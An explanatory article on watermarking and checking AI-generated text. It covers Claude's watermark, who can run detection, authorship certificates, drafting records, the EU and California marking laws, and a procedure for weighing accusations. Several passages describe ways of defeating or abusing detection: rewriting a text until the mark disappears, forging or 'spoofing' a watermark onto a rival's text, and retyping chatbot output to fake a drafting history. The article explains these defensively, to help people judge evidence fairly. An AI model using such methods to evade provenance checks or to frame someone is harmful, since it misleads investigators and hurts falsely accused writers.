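Reports in 2026 that Claude watermarks its text are correct. Anthropic announced the plan on 14 August in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) and says the method is a version of SynthID-Text. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that support the watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark applies worldwide, including through other companies' cloud services. It may be unreliable on six older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

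Most people can't check text for Claude's watermark. Stellman (2026) complained about this on 20 November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, and it was still true in early December. Anthropic offers detection as a private preview to eligible organisations, such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions, and to some businesses that must check their own output. Individual writers can only register interest.

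This secrecy makes the watermark harder to defeat, because someone with unlimited access to the detector could keep rewriting a marked text until the mark was no longer detected, and someone with the key could forge the mark. The Code of Practice also lets companies restrict text checks to verified experts because the results can be misleading, but only until better methods exist.

But restricted access favours the accuser. A university may be able to test an essay that the student could not test before handing it in, and readers of a newspaper's exposé may have to take its test result on trust. The Code partly remedies this by requiring companies that sign it to let users download a digitally signed result containing a hash of the tested text, the identity of the checking tool and the time. Such a file would be much better evidence than a screenshot of a detector score, because it links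 the result to an exact text and time.

### What a match proves

A watermark match on a long text is good evidence that the AI system supplied many of its words, but it does not show whose ideas they express. Anthropic says that its watermark "cannot distinguish" text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout because Claude chose every word, so a novelist who had Claude translate a book she wrote alone would fail a watermark check. Virginia Dignum says she used chatbots to polish a few sentences per chapter. Someone who used Claude that way might pass, because light proofreading may leave no detectable mark.

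Anthropic has explained its checker twice without giving an error rate. Anyone who relies on a match should ask what false positive rate the threshold allows, and whether that rate applies to texts as long as the one checked.

Someone can also plant a watermark in a text that should not have one. Dathathri and colleagues list this "spoofing" among the known attacks on watermarks. In the crudest version, which needs no technical skill, an accuser could ask Claude to rewrite a rival's article slightly and then submit the copy for testing. Investigators can prevent this by testing the version the author published.

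### Why a missing mark proves so little

A text without a Claude watermark may come from another company's model, which has a different key or no watermark. Someone may have paraphrased the text, translated it with other software or mixed it with their own writing. It may be too short for a watermark to be detected, or older than the watermark. People can also run openly available models on their own computers, where nobody can force them to keep the watermark.

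The formula that turns a detector's flag into a probability also shows how unequal the two results are. Each row below starts with a 10% chance, before anyone checks, that AI made the work. The assumed rates are invented.

| Finding | Assumption | Chance that AI made it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | The check catches 40% of all AI texts and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 human ones | 99.8% |
| No watermark found | The same | 6.3% |
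| Photograph has no camera credential | 2% of genuine photographs have one, and no fakes do | 10.2% |

A detected watermark is almost conclusive evidence that AI was involved. But failing to find one lowers suspicion only a little, so an accused writer can't use a negative result as proof of innocence.

The last row shows why nobody should treat a missing credential as a sign of guilt. Nearly all genuine photographs lack one, so its absence barely changes the odds. This may not hold as credentials spread. If 90% of genuine photographs carried them, the figure in that row would rise from 10.2% to 53%, and a person with an old phone, or a witness who had removed the record for safety, would look like a probable forger. Investigators would need to ask why the credential was missing before drawing a conclusion.

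### Certificates of human authorship

Some writers try to answer the accusation in advance by having their work certified as human-made. ProudlyHuman, which Australia's former chief scientist Alan Finkel founded with Trevor Woods, sells such certificates, like the one for Pope Leo's *Maps of Hope*. In the process the Reuters Institute describes, applicants verify an email address and phone number, pay a fee and declare that they made no more than minimal use of generative AI. ProudlyHuman then runs the text through several AI detectors and combines their results into a probability that it is AI-generated. If the probability is above a set limit, ProudlyHuman refuses the certificate. A human reviewer looks at unclear cases, and applicants can appeal.

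The declaration has some value, because a writer who lies in it has more to lose if caught. The identity check shows that the applicant controls a phone, which has no bearing on who wrote the book. Most of the remaining checks depend on detectors, so detector errors can make a certificate wrong.

For a certifier, AI text that passes as human is a more worrying error than human text flagged as AI, and a much more common one. Suppose the combined detectors pass 99.9% of human texts and 30% of AI texts. If 10% of applicants used AI, 3.2% of the certified works would still be AI-written. An applicant who wants to cheat can improve the odds by running the text through commercial detectors and rewriting it until it passes. Pangram missed 86% of AI texts in Indicator's deliberately difficult test. If the same share passed here, 8.7% of certified works would be AI-written, which is so close to the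 10% among applicants that the certificate would mean almost nothing.

Being refused a certificate doesn't prove AI use either. Finkel says ProudlyHuman tells unsuccessful applicants only that it "could not confirm" human authorship, because an honest writer may have failed. That wording is fair, but if a refusal leaked, opponents could easily use it to accuse the writer of using AI.

ProudlyHuman also checks that the published text matches the one it certified, and lets readers raise concerns. The No AI Movement sells audited certificates and gives away an unaudited label. Books by People validates publishers' titles. These labels follow different rules, so a reader has to find out what each issuer checked.

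### Drafting histories and keystroke records

A drafting history is the best defence available to most writers because it records the work as it happens. Google Docs and Word can save each version with a timestamp, so an examiner can see how the text grew. Illingworth also advises writers to keep dated copies and rough notes.

A version history is stronger evidence when someone other than the writer records the dates. A writer can't easily backdate a history that Google stores, but the dates in Git, which E. M. Wolkovich used for her manuscript, come from the writer's own computer and are easy to change. Uploading each version to an outside service creates an independent record that it existed by the upload date.

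Illingworth also recommends a log of AI use, with one line per session giving the date, the tool, the request, and which suggestions the writer accepted or rejected. The log is only the writer's word, but it commits the writer to specific claims that others can check against the saved versions. If Stanley Druckenmiller had kept one, he could have shown which of the chatbot's suggestions he rejected.

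Keystroke-recording programs such as Grammarly Authorship show which passages a writer typed and which they pasted, and can replay the work. A large pasted block is a reason to ask where the text came from, but it doesn't prove AI use. People also paste from their own notes, and those who dictate, as Neel Nanda does, may produce a whole draft at once.

A cheat can fake any of these records by retyping a chatbot's text, and some browser extensions will type it out slowly, with pauses and mistakes. Staged typing usually runs straight from beginning to end, so a history full of reordered sections and discarded arguments is more convincing. A chatbot could supply those too, but faking them would take considerable work.

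These records may also expose private information, such as a journalist's confidential sources, a cruel sentence the writer deleted, or the hours at which someone works. Typing rhythm can help identify a person and may reveal a disability. Writers should keep such records under their own control and, if they choose, show them to one examiner who agrees to keep them private. An institution that required everyone to record their keystrokes would be monitoring many innocent people to catch a few cheats, and would still miss the most determined ones.

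### Marking laws in Europe and California

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on its output, whether text, images, audio or video. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

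The law leaves much text unmarked. Companies need not mark content that was already circulating before 2 August, according to the law firm Cobalt. Another firm, Paul, Weiss, lists an exception for tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. It requires a watermark on plain text longer than 200 tokens, and usually both a watermark and signed metadata on images, audio and video. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but as of September 2026 it did not include xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Companies that offer their systems in the EU without signing still have the same legal duty, but they have to show compliance another way.

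For now, an investigator may have to try each company's checker in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their checkers work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal that shows which checker to use. The Code says that detection without marks, which is what Pangram does, was not mature enough in June 2026 to meet the Act's requirements. Those requirements cover altered and disguised content of every kind, which is harder to detect than ordinary chatbot prose.

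People who publish AI output have a separate duty to label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. But text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, as the European Commission explains. The review must be substantive and include fact-checking, according to the law firm William Fry, and the responsible person or organisation must be publicly identifiable. A European newspaper could therefore publish a column like Druckenmiller's without a label if its editors had properly checked it. A missing label does not show that a person wrote the text, or that the newspaper broke the law.

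California's AI Transparency Act helps even less with disputes about writing, because its requirements for AI providers do not cover text. Providers with more than a million monthly users must put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and offer a free detection tool. An amendment signed in October 2025 moved the Act's starting date to 2 August 2026. Under the amended timetable, large online platforms must let users see provenance data from January 2027, and makers of new cameras and phones must offer a way to record it from January 2028.

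Both laws regulate companies and publishers. Neither sets a standard of proof for accusing a writer.

### A procedure for handling an accusation

An editor, university or employer who may punish someone needs a procedure for testing the charge, and so does a journalist who plans to name the accused, but a reader deciding whether to finish an article does not. The accuser should carry the burden of proof throughout, because innocent people often have no record of how they worked.

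1. **Define the charge.** Ask the accuser which passages are in dispute, and whether AI supposedly wrote them, edited them or made up their content. Then check which uses the rules allowed. This can establish that there is no case, for example because the author disclosed a permitted use.

2. **Save the evidence.** Keep the published version, the original file and any earlier copies, with dates. This establishes what everyone is testing, and protects both sides against later changes or a doctored copy.

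3. **Check the content.** Look up the references, quotations and figures. This can establish that the work is unreliable, whoever wrote it. A correct result leaves the question of authorship open.

4. **Look for positive marks.** Search for leftover traces, read any Content Credentials, and ask an eligible organisation to run a watermark check and provide the signed result. A match can establish that a particular AI system probably handled the work. If nothing turns up, record that the search was inconclusive.

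5. **Ask the author in private.** Put specific questions, show the evidence and allow time for an answer. An admission establishes the use that the author admits to, and no more. Refusing to answer is not an admission.

6. **Examine drafting records, if the author offers them.** One person should do this in confidence. A detailed history stored by an outside service can make independent writing much more likely, but it can't rule out retyped AI text. A missing history establishes nothing.

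7. **Use a detector only as supporting evidence.** Scan the whole text once, note the software version, and scan comparable work by the same author from before ChatGPT. A flag on the new work alone can make AI wording likely. It can't show who supplied the ideas, and it should never decide the case by itself.

8. **State the narrowest finding that the evidence supports.** "Claude probably processed this chapter" is a different finding from "Claude wrote this book". If the evidence is inconclusive, say so and impose no penalty. If the charge was public and turns out to be false, publish the correction just as prominently.

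Someone who calls a recording fake should point to specific evidence of fabrication, as draft rule 901(c) would require in American federal courts. An investigator can then look for the original file, a camera credential, other recordings of the event and witnesses. A valid credential can establish that a device captured the file, and independent footage can establish that the event happened.
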